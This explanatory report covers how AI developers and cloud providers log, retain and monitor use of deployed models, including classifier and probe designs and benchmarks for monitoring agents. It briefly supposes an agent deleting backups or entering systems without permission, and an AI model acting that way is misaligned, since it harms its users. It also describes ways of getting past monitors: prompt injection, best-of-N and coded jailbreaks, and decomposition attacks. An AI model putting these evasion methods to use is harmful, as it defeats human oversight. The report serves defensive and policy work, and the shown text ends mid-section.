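# Monitoring the misuse of deployed AI models: what developers do, what law can require, and why open-weight models differ

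## What misuse monitoring is and who is able to do it

Misuse monitoring means recording, scanning and reviewing how people use an AI model after its release, to find those who use it to do harm. The models monitored are mostly large language models, which answer written requests (prompts), write software and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though each law defines the term in its own way. These companies test their models before release, but testing cannot show who will later use a model or what they will intend. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue more generally that risk arises from real use and that information from before deployment cannot fully predict it.

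Whether anyone can monitor misuse depends largely on whose computers run the model. A developer has records of what people do in its own app, but not of what they do with a model they download and run at home. For many business users, the records are split among an app maker, a cloud company and the developer.

### Misuse, error and agents that exceed their instructions

In this report, misuse means that a person or group uses a model for a harmful purpose that law or the developer's terms forbid. If a nurse asks a model for a dose and gets a wrong figure, the patient may die, but this is a model error rather than misuse because the nurse had no harmful purpose. An agent (a model connected to tools such as a browser or a mail account, which works through a task in many steps) can also cause harm by taking an action that nobody authorised. For example, a user might ask it to tidy a company's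 files, and it might delete the backups or enter a system it has no permission to enter. The user may be the first victim of such an action.

Misuse, model errors and unauthorised actions by an agent call for different evidence. Investigators find misuse by studying an account's pattern of requests over time, and the person behind the account has reason to hide it. They find errors by comparing the model's answers with the truth, and users often report errors unprompted. They find unauthorised actions by comparing the agent's steps with its instructions. A team that confuses the three may suspend a user who did nothing wrong.

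These boundaries are not clear, though. Suppose a stranger hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page sends him its user's passwords. The stranger is misusing the agent, but he has no account with the developer, and closing the user's account would only punish the victim.

Monitoring teams also have no complete list of misuses to look for. Risk managers ask companies to list a product's "foreseeable misuses" alongside its intended uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the frameworks for doing this are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

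### Closed and open-weight models

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Users can reach a closed model only through servers that the developer or its partners control. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see how people use the copies they download, as a later section explains.

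Developers can often see how people use their closed models. But arrangements with partners that provide access to these models vary, and some partners have prevented the developer from seeing any of the use that goes through them.

### Four routes to the user

The simplest route to a model is the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai. The developer registers the user, receives the prompt, runs the model and returns the answer. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company routinely keeps prompts and answers from its consumer apps.

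Other firms can build products that send prompts to the developer's servers through its programming interface, or API. Stein and colleagues give the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning app built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The firm knows its users, but the developer knows them only as far as the firm chooses to identify them. Some firms also have a zero data retention contract, under which the developer does not store prompts and answers after processing them, apart from stated exceptions.

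The third route is through a cloud company that resells the model. These arrangements vary too much to treat as a single category. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, sells models from many developers through a service named Bedrock. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that only the Bedrock team controls, so the developer can't see logs, prompts or answers, even if the model is closed.

That arrangement changed in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had designated it a "Covered Model", which Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as one whose capabilities create elevated risk if misused. At launch, AWS required customers to opt in to data sharing before they could call the model. InfoQ (2026) observed that some teams had chosen Bedrock because their data never left AWS. AWS later dropped the sharing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps prompts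 and answers for the Fable models itself, may have its own staff review them, and passes none of the content to Anthropic. Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access, but AWS now carries it out.

Google Cloud, by contrast, logs every prompt and answer for other companies' models that it classes as "Advanced AI", a list that includes Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and several of OpenAI's. Both Google and the model's developer run automated tools over the logs. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the customer must also switch on sharing with Anthropic, and Google Cloud then passes the logs to Anthropic in real time. According to Anthropic's help page, the retained data stays in Google's cloud, which is hard to reconcile with Google's account unless Anthropic examines the logs without keeping a copy.

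Microsoft has different monitoring arrangements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It hosts OpenAI's models itself as "Azure Direct Models" and states that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. Authorised Microsoft employees review what its monitoring flags. With Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft holds the customer's identity and Anthropic holds the conversation. Microsoft explains that customers sign in through its identity service, while Anthropic runs the model and processes the data. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* confirms Anthropic's role. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's safeguards can send flagged content to its own Trust and Safety staff even when the model runs on Microsoft's hardware.

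The last route is to download the model. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, whoever downloads a model chooses where it runs and is responsible for the data. Cloud companies and app makers also run open-weight models on rented servers, and Stein and colleagues point out that a host still receives the usage data in that case. The host can therefore monitor for misuse, but it may not do so. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps suspicious traffic to OpenAI's closed models for later analysis but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule.

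The table below shows who holds what data on each route. "Holds" means only that the data passes through a company's systems, since how long the company keeps it is a separate choice. On the API and cloud routes, the customer also has its own prompts and the model's answers, and knows who its users are.

| Route | Who holds the user's identity | Who holds the prompts and the answers | Who holds the tool calls |
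|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer | Developer | Developer, for tools its app runs |
| Developer's API | Customer firm; the developer knows the firm | Customer firm and developer | Customer firm runs them; developer sees the request and any result sent back |
| Cloud: Claude Fable on AWS | AWS knows the account holder | AWS, not Anthropic | Customer runs them; AWS sees requests and returned results |
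| Cloud: Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google knows the account holder | Google and Anthropic | Customer runs them; Google and Anthropic see requests and returned results |
| Cloud: OpenAI models on Microsoft | Microsoft knows the account holder | Microsoft, not OpenAI | Customer runs them; Microsoft sees requests and returned results |
| Cloud: Claude on Microsoft | Microsoft knows the account holder | Anthropic | Customer runs them; Anthropic sees requests and returned results |
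| Download, run on one's own machine | The person who runs it | The person who runs it | The person who runs it |

The last column concerns tool calls, which are a model's requests for another program to do something, such as search the web, run code or send a message. The model writes the request as part of its answer, and ordinary software carries it out. Whoever receives the answer therefore sees what the model requested, but if the tool runs on the customer's machine, only the customer knows for certain what happened next. The column's entries are inferred from this mechanism and would change wherever a provider runs the tool on its own servers.

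### One fraud ring on four routes

Suppose five people run an investment scam. They use a model to write friendly messages to strangers, translate the replies and draft pages for a fake brokerage. An AI agent sends the messages through a mail account. Almost none of their prompts look criminal on their own (for example, "make this warmer and shorter").

The ring opens twenty accounts in the developer's own app. The developer has every conversation, along with the email addresses and payment cards behind the accounts. An analyst could notice that twenty seemingly unrelated customers are all promoting the same brokerage, and that six of them share a card. She cannot see a victim transfer his savings. The victim's bank can see the transfer but doesn't know that a model wrote the letters.

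If the ring instead subscribes to a letter-writing product from a small software firm that calls the model through the API, the firm can see the ring's accounts. The developer sees only one customer, the firm, whose traffic mixes the scam with thousands of honest letters. The developer may notice the brokerage's name recurring, but without user identifiers it cannot tell whether one person or twenty are responsible. It must either ask the firm or cut off the honest users as well. If the firm has zero data retention, the developer can scan each message as it passes but has no earlier ones to compare it with. Anthropic requires retention by default on its strongest models because, it says, some attacks become visible only across many requests.

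If the fraud ring uses a cloud provider, it registers a shell company and opens an AWS account. AWS has the company's billing details, and it also has the ring's messages if the ring uses a Fable model. Anthropic sees nothing, although its analysts may have seen the same scam in Anthropic's own app a month earlier. When AWS detects a possible violation, it may ask for an explanation by emailing the address on the account, which belongs to the ring. The ring also has little need for the strongest model, so it could use the older Claude Opus 4.8, for which AWS does not retain traffic, whatever the customer's settings.

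If the scam ring moves to Claude on Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic has the messages and Microsoft has the sign-in records, so one company must ask the other for its data before the two can be combined. If the ring uses Fable 5 on Google Cloud, both Google and Anthropic can read the scam messages. If it spreads its work over all three clouds, each company sees only part of the activity.

Finally the ring downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computer, so no AI company sees the prompts or the outputs. Only the mail provider, the company that hosts the fake brokerage's website, the banks and the victims can still see any of the fraud.

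### Four duties that debate often merges

"Companies should have to monitor misuse" can mean at least four things. A company might have to look for misuse by running classifiers (programs, often models, that label a prompt, an answer or an account as suspect) and having people check the results. It might have to keep records of use. It might have to report what it finds to an authority. Or it might have to give a public body, or researchers that body approves, data on how people use its model. A law that requires this last kind of sharing is called a data-access mandate.

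Companies already separate these tasks in their own terms. Microsoft's automated review checks prompts and answers without storing them. According to the version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* in effect in early June 2026, the company ran classifiers over traffic, stored none of it, and reserved the right to send developers the classifiers' statistics but not the content. Different parties can also do the checking and the storing. The Stack reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was working with more than 100 customers on a system in which the customer stores the data and Anthropic's automated tools monitor it there.

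Legislatures can also impose these duties separately. Stein and colleagues cite the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which empowers the national statistics office to make businesses submit specified data through binding surveys. A business can meet this duty of access without searching for wrongdoing. They also cite the EU's AI Act, which covers post-market monitoring (gathering information on a product's risks once it is on sale) in Article 72 and the reporting of serious incidents in Article 73. US federal law on child sexual abuse material requires online providers to report apparent material that they learn of, but not to search for it.

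Any one of these duties or rights may not stop the fraud ring on its own. If developers only have a duty to report, one that never looks for misuse has nothing to report and still complies, which gives developers a reason not to look. If they only have a duty to look, a developer can find the ring, close its accounts and tell no one, and the ring can then open accounts elsewhere. A regulator's right of access is of little use if the company has deleted its records or never kept any. A duty only to keep records creates an archive of private conversations that nobody has to review. This should worry privacy advocates most, because users bear the full loss of privacy and get the least protection in return.

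### Three kinds of information after deployment

Misuse is only one of the things people may want to know about a model in use. Ziosi and colleagues, following Stein and colleagues, divide this information into three categories.

Integration and usage data show which firms build on a model, in which sectors and regions, and how much they use it. The company that hosts the model usually has these figures. Application-level data show what people do inside a product, and include conversation logs, agents' activity logs and users' complaints. The maker of the application usually has these. Impact and incident data record what happened in the world, from a single fraud to a change in employment, and come from victims, surveys, journalists and public bodies as well as companies.

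Most misuse monitoring uses application-level data, because it contains the ring's messages. The other two kinds of data can add what the messages leave out. Integration and usage data might include a jump in traffic from a letter-writing firm that has gained few customers, which might prompt someone to look. Incident data, such as a victim's complaint to the police, may supply the brokerage's name to search for. Stein and colleagues therefore argue for linking all three, and want governments to take the lead because companies have limited incentives to share their data.

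The links are currently weak. Some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish anonymised usage statistics, but Ziosi and colleagues judge that disclosure is limited overall and that practices at the application level are inconsistent. Once the ring runs its own copy of a model, incident data may be all that outsiders have. Public incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, which favour cases that attract attention over the most likely or most severe ones, so the number of entries cannot be used to estimate how many such rings exist.

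## Choosing what to record and how long to keep it

A monitoring team can search only the records the provider has kept, so before building any detection system, the provider has to decide which parts of each exchange to record and when to delete them.

### What each kind of record helps to find

Identity and payment data, such as email addresses, phone numbers and card details, link accounts, for example by showing that six of the fraud ring's twenty accounts share a card. They also help a provider recognise a banned customer who returns under a new name. Network data (internet addresses, device details, times of use) can do the same even if the ring uses a different card for each account, since all twenty may still log in from one flat. Network data also help providers detect stolen credentials. Anthropic has seen misuse through stolen business credentials, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s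 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that this is hard to spot because each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own. A change in the pattern of use may reveal the theft, for instance when a bank's key starts being used through the night from another country.

Prompts show what the user asked for, and an analyst can search them for a name such as that of the fake brokerage. Answers show what the user received. If someone asks for ransomware and the model refuses, the provider has an attempt to monitor, but if the model supplies working code, there may be victims to warn.

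Recording tool calls matters most when the user directs an agent, because the user may type very little. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation that Anthropic documented in September, in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The operation targeted roughly 50 organisations. An investigator who had only the human's prompts would probably miss most of this activity.

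Classifier scores are the smallest records, often a label and a number, and they disclose little of the text. Many scores together can still reveal an attack. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. A few hundred high scores from one account in an hour would point to such an attack even after the provider had deleted every prompt.

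None of these records shows what a user does with an answer. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) describes a hypothetical user who asks a chatbot for an email requesting an overdue payment. The user may be running a phishing scam or may just find it awkward to ask an acquaintance for money, and the chat log is the same in both cases. Identity and network data can help, because a scammer is more likely to need the same email for hundreds of people.

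US law generally lets a provider keep such logs. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to users' communications, but *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) lists exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business, and protecting the provider's own rights and property. Companies usually claim consent through their privacy policies, though the paper notes that lawyers often question whether that is enough.

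### Retention periods at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The table below draws on OpenAI's developer documentation and its terms for business customers, and on Anthropic's commercial terms, consumer terms and *API and data retention*. Google's row gives the terms it published in 2025.

| Provider | Consumer app | Business workspace | API, by default | Flagged records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers set the period | Up to 30 days | No fixed limit; longer if law requires it or if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
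| Anthropic | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | The organisation sets the period | 30 days as the "standard" setting | Prompts and answers up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Google (2025 terms) | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 72 hours with history switched off | The administrator sets the period | 55 days on the Gemini API | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |

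The most common retention period is thirty days, but when it starts varies. In a consumer app, it starts when the user deletes a chat, so the developer may keep an undeleted chat for years. For an API, it starts when the request arrives.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether it retains ordinary API traffic. The company's console labels 30-day retention "standard", but *API and data retention* says Anthropic does not keep conversation content by default, except for its Covered Models. An investigator looking into misuse of an older Claude model should assume that conversations are kept for 30 days at most.

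The API also stores two kinds of data that customers easily confuse. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may hold prompts, answers and classifier outputs, to enforce its policies. It separately keeps what it calls application state, which is data a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file. A customer can switch off abuse monitoring logs and still have plenty of data stored as application state.

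### Zero data retention and the strongest models

Under zero data retention, a provider can still run automated checks while it handles a request, and the arrangement covers only some users and products. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI has never offered zero data retention to people on the Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Anthropic's version excludes its consumer apps, its web console and most of its agent-hosting service.

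Some features need to store data even when the customer has a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic keeps batch jobs (large sets of requests for later processing) for 29 days, and it keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. It warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features, so a firm with a zero-retention agreement can still leave documents on Anthropic's servers by using one.

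Other exceptions concern misuse. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review, regardless of the contract. Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it lists flagged content and legal holds among the exceptions to its older zero-retention arrangement.

Providers also pass some of the work to the customer. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention, and an approved firm becomes responsible for making its users follow OpenAI's policies and for any legally required moderation or reporting.

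Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic excludes its strongest models from ordinary zero retention. The exclusion covers Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding Mythos models, the latest of which Anthropic designated on 9 November 2026. If an organisation with zero retention sends a request to Fable 5 on Anthropic's API, it gets an error message. As an exception, Anthropic has offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models for their own internal applications, but it may withdraw the offer, for example after misuse.

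OpenAI offers zero retention to approved API customers even for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. But it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for a given customer and model after written notice. Under one form of withdrawal, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted form and bars human review unless the law requires it. Under the other, which it calls Safety Retention, its staff may read content that classifiers flag if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Advance notice is fair to an honest firm whose users are under suspicion, but it also alerts a firm that is itself the suspect.

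Both companies have since tried to benefit from stored records without holding them. In November 2026, Anthropic released a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the customer keeps 30 days of prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans over the stored data and alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot open the conversations. The "Safety Case" report sent to the customer contains no prompts or answers, so the customer's staff must look them up in their own storage.

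OpenAI previewed its counterpart, Private Safety Processing, in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems compare related interactions in storage that the customer controls. The customer gets the full alert. OpenAI learns only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account.

These designs suit a bank when someone has stolen its key or an employee is misusing the model, because the bank wants to find the culprit and has people cleared to read the logs. They would also help the fraud ring's shell company, because the ring would receive the alert and hold the only copy of the evidence. The provider could still close the account, but it could not read the letters, and if the alert was false it would have to rely on whatever the customer chose to show it. The designs therefore depend a good deal on how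 carefully providers vet applicants.

### When a cloud company resells the model

Customers who use a model through a cloud service need to know which company processes their data, and the product's name may mislead them. AWS sells Claude in two forms. Anthropic handles the data for "Claude Platform on AWS", under the same rules as its own API, while Amazon handles the data for Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud also offers Claude in two forms, "Anthropic managed" and "Google managed". On either cloud, the two forms may use an identical model, but a different company keeps the records and is responsible for them.

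The company that processes the data normally also runs the monitoring, as AWS and its reviewers do for the Fable models on Bedrock. If a customer adopts Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud company operates the safeguards and keeps all the data in its environment, but neither its staff nor Anthropic's can read the conversations. On Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic processes the data, and a Claude customer with zero retention must open a separate Azure subscription to use a Covered Model. Help Net Security reported in November that the new safeguards were still to come to Microsoft's platform.

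Microsoft itself monitors OpenAI's models on Azure and stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, according to a reply on Microsoft Q&A (2025). Customers who meet extra eligibility criteria can apply for "modified abuse monitoring". If Microsoft approves, it stores no prompts or answers for that subscription. Microsoft concedes that detection may be less accurate without human review. It still notifies the customer of suspected abuse and may interrupt the service if the customer doesn't respond.

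A customer who wants an exemption should therefore apply to the company that processes the data. Anthropic's temporary exemption partly departs from this rule, because either Anthropic or the cloud provider may contact eligible organisations.

### A tip that arrives after 45 days

Suppose the fraud ring writes its letters on 1 March. On 15 April, 45 days later, a bank that has traced several victims' transfers gives the developer the name of the fake brokerage.

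If the ring used an API with a 30-day retention period, the provider deleted the letters on 31 March. The developer still has the ring's account and payment details, but can't link them to the brokerage unless the bank can also supply an email address or a card number. The search may still succeed if the ring is active, because the developer holds everything from 16 March onwards. Deletion therefore mainly hinders investigations of campaigns that have ended. Under a 55-day period like Google's, the letters would remain available for another ten days.

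Now suppose a classifier flagged one letter on 1 March, perhaps because it promised guaranteed returns. Anthropic's terms allow it to keep that exchange for two years. The analyst finds the brokerage's name in it, identifies the account and follows the shared card to five others. She does not recover the letters the classifier didn't flag, which are nearly all of the letters in this scam. If the tip came after three years instead of 45 days, she might find only the classifier's score and no text. An outside tip is most useful when the classifier has flagged nothing, and keeping flagged records for longer does not help in those cases.

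Under zero retention, the developer never stored the letters. It has a contract, some invoices and perhaps a few classifier results, which might show that a message scored high on 1 March but not what it contained. The developer can ask its customer, which may find the ring in minutes if it is an honest letter-writing firm with its own logs. But if the customer is the ring, asking would warn it to move on. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would not change this much, because the customer has to keep its copy for only 30 days and may have deleted it by 15 April.

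In the developer's own app, any chats that the ring left in its history are still there. If the ring deleted them on 1 March, they were gone from the back end by 31 March, except for any that the developer had flagged. Letting users control deletion therefore protects criminals who are careful to delete their chats, as well as other users.

### The case for keeping less

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. Prompts contain a lot of personal data, often about people who never used the model, as when a doctor pastes in a patient's letter or a manager asks for help with a dismissal. The regulation sets no number of days, and its recitals recognise fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. A provider can rely on those interests but must then explain why it needs the retention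 period it has chosen. Help Net Security observes that Anthropic argues for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without showing that the period must be 30 days. Anthropic also has not said how long a period of traffic its new safeguards scan at once, which makes it hard to judge what an attacker could hide by working slowly.

Stored conversations are also a target for theft. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included users' chats. Anthropic responds to such concerns with strict access controls. It says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it keeps for Covered Models, only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. Such controls protect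 better against curious employees than against intruders who bypass them, while not storing a conversation at all removes the risk that the provider will lose it.

Businesses have their own objections to retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated firms accepted the security argument for it but still could not use the company's models, because they had to notify their own customers and update contracts to add another company that holds their data. Some must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Metz quotes Anthropic's earlier admission that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. Storing the data in the customer's own cloud answers these objections fairly well, but it doesn't help consumers, whose chats stay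 with the developer.

Courts can also override a developer's decision to delete data. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary API traffic and chats that consumers had deleted, including temporary ones. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new data under the order ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved.

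For more than four months, users who pressed "delete" did not get the deletion that OpenAI's policy had promised. The order had nothing to do with misuse, and OpenAI said that it held the data in a separate system open only to a small legal and security team, so the loss of privacy did little to improve its monitoring. A court can always override a promise to delete data after 30 days, though defenders of retention can fairly answer that such orders are rare and that a judge can narrow them. Most of the customers this order spared had contracts that already limited what OpenAI kept.

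These objections apply most strongly to keeping the text of conversations. They are weaker for a classifier score or a note that two accounts share a payment card, though both are still personal data. When Anthropic flags a chat, it already keeps the scores for longer than the text. A provider could go further by deleting unflagged text early and keeping account links and scores for longer. Under that policy, the provider's analyst would still be unable to search for the brokerage's name on 15 April, but given one account, she could find the other nineteen. Providers can also study conversations in aggregate without showing them to staff, as the next section describes.

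### Encrypted and confidential processing

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to the provider and in storage. The provider's server has to decrypt the prompt to run the model, and someone with enough control of the server could then read it. Customer-held keys do not prevent this, since they protect only the stored copy.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent a machine's operator from reading prompts and answers while the model processes them. The processor sets aside a region of memory and encrypts it with keys that the operator does not have. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software requests a signed statement from the hardware of which program is running in that region. It checks the signature and compares the program's fingerprint with the expected one. If both checks pass, the software sends the prompt in a form that can be decrypted only inside the region.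 The model runs there, and the answer is encrypted before it leaves.

OpenAI began a closed test of a service like this, Private Inference, in November 2026. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, compares it to Apple's handling of Siri requests in the cloud. According to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, from the Chinese site IT之家, OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the test customers or a launch date, so outsiders cannot yet check how much the service conceals.

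If such a system works as intended, it hides prompts, answers and requests for tools from the provider's staff, though it need not hide who pays for the account, when requests arrive or how large they are. Monitoring can continue if the classifier runs inside the protected region and sends out only a label, and OpenAI intends to pair Private Inference with Private Safety Processing for this purpose. The provider would no longer be able to read a flagged conversation, or return to one that the classifier missed and learn from it. Adding a new search quietly would also be harder, because changing the program changes its fingerprint. Privacy advocates will see that as a benefit, but investigators who want to run a new search after a tip may not.

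De Mello Barreto discusses two ways of going further. The first is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Companies were still developing the technique for AI models when he wrote in 2025. The second is for the provider to supply a model that runs on the user's own device. He expects that with either one, the provider could not access conversations unless someone seized the device. He cites Meta as a precedent, since it reports child abuse images that it finds on public Facebook feeds but cannot look for them in WhatsApp's encrypted messages.

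## Detecting misuse in live traffic

Providers can look for misuse when someone opens an account, while the model writes an answer, and after a conversation ends. They can also compare many conversations or accounts, which matters most for detecting a fraud ring whose letters look harmless one at a time.

### Checks at sign-up

Before letting anyone use a model, a provider can ask for a phone number, a payment card or company documents and compare them with the details of accounts it has banned. The check runs once per customer, so it costs little, but it turns away some honest people who lack the right documents. Providers can also use the results to decide how strictly to moderate an account. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, SpaceXAI, which runs the Grok chatbot, varies its moderation by account type and regards paid US accounts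 as less risky than free or foreign ones. That policy would also benefit a fraudster who has a US payment card.

Even strict sign-up checks don't stop a criminal who uses somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole API keys and used one, which belonged to a real customer, for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

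### Classifiers that can stop an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A classifier can score the text as it grows, and the provider's software can cut the answer off when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also cuts off more answers to honest users.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that uses one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. The team first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generated example conversations for each entry, and the team varied them with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).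 The answer classifier learned from these examples to predict whether a whole answer would be harmful after seeing only its opening.

In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The paper's better-known result comes from an earlier prototype, which refused far more requests than the later version. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on that prototype without finding a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten target questions.

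When separate classifiers scored the prompt and the answer, an attacker could evade them by scattering a request through harmless text, or by getting an answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the prompt. The exchange classifier was more robust but took 50% more compute to run.

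Two changes reduced the computation needed for monitoring. The first was a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The second was an activation probe, a very small classifier whose input is the internal numbers a model already computes while writing. The paper estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

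In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the probe's and classifier's scores with nearly equal weights. Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

The table gives the published figures. The four rows from Cunningham and colleagues show computing use relative to their own version of the 2025 design, which they set at 100.

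| System | Production queries refused | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks that testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, prompt and answer classifiers | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% on top of the model's own cost | Not comparable |
| Cunningham and colleagues, prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
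| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe plus classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

The cost saving is large and well supported. The drop in refusals is smaller than the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests, because the paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries. These rates include all refusals, some of which were presumably correct, so the new design wrongly refuses at most 0.05% of queries. Nobody has published the actual rate of false refusals.

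There is even less evidence on jailbreaks. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the older design's rate. Experts outside the paid testing programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, for the two-stage cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Evasion can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one evasion attack and to 49% under another.

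Google has used a similar design to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only when the probe's score was neither clearly high nor clearly low. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed. The paper measures a weighted mix of misses and false alarms on test sets, so its results cannot be compared with Anthropic's refusal rates. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones. New probe designs did better on long prompts, but they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

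According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage of OpenAI's cascade checks only whether content relates to a sensitive field such as biology. If it does, a classifier that uses more compute examines it. This must send many legitimate questions from biologists to the second stage, but it also means an attacker has to hide the topic as well as the intent.

These classifiers cover only the subjects they were trained on. Anthropic's published results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence of how well a classifier would detect investment fraud. A provider that wants to cover many subjects may need to run many probes at once. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that each probe must then be small, fast and accurate, and that staff must be able to explain its decisions. Ordinary probes make those decisions hard to explain because a reviewer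 sees a high score with no readable reason for it.

### Scanning stored conversations

Once a conversation has ended, nobody is waiting for an answer, so the provider can use a slower and larger model and give it the whole conversation. The provider can also search again after learning something new, such as the name of the fake brokerage, as long as it still has the letters. Scanning more text takes more computing power and intrudes more on privacy.

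The drawback is that the user already has the answer. This matters more with agents, which may send stolen data somewhere before any scan runs. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested whether monitors flag such conversations in time. They built about 6,200 simulated agent transcripts. Some contained a decomposition attack, in which the user splits a harmful goal into innocuous requests, and others contained instructions that an outsider had planted in a tool's output.

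A monitor received credit only if its first alarm fell within the "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In the paper's worked example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would come before any evidence of harm, and one at message 71 would come too late.

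The monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at separating harmful transcripts from harmless ones. Given one of each, they would score the harmful one higher about 95% of the time for decomposition attacks, in which the user splits up the goal, and 99% of the time for planted instructions. But all 17 versions tested were poor at raising the alarm inside the window for decomposition attacks. These results are better for later scanning, which only has to find the conversation, than for a system that must stop the agent. Even for later scanning, the figures overstate how well the monitors would work in practice, because the researchers' timing test lets them flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which is more than any provider could review.

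### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is so rare that even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider handles one billion conversations, of which 1,000 are seriously harmful. These figures and the error rates that follow are invented.
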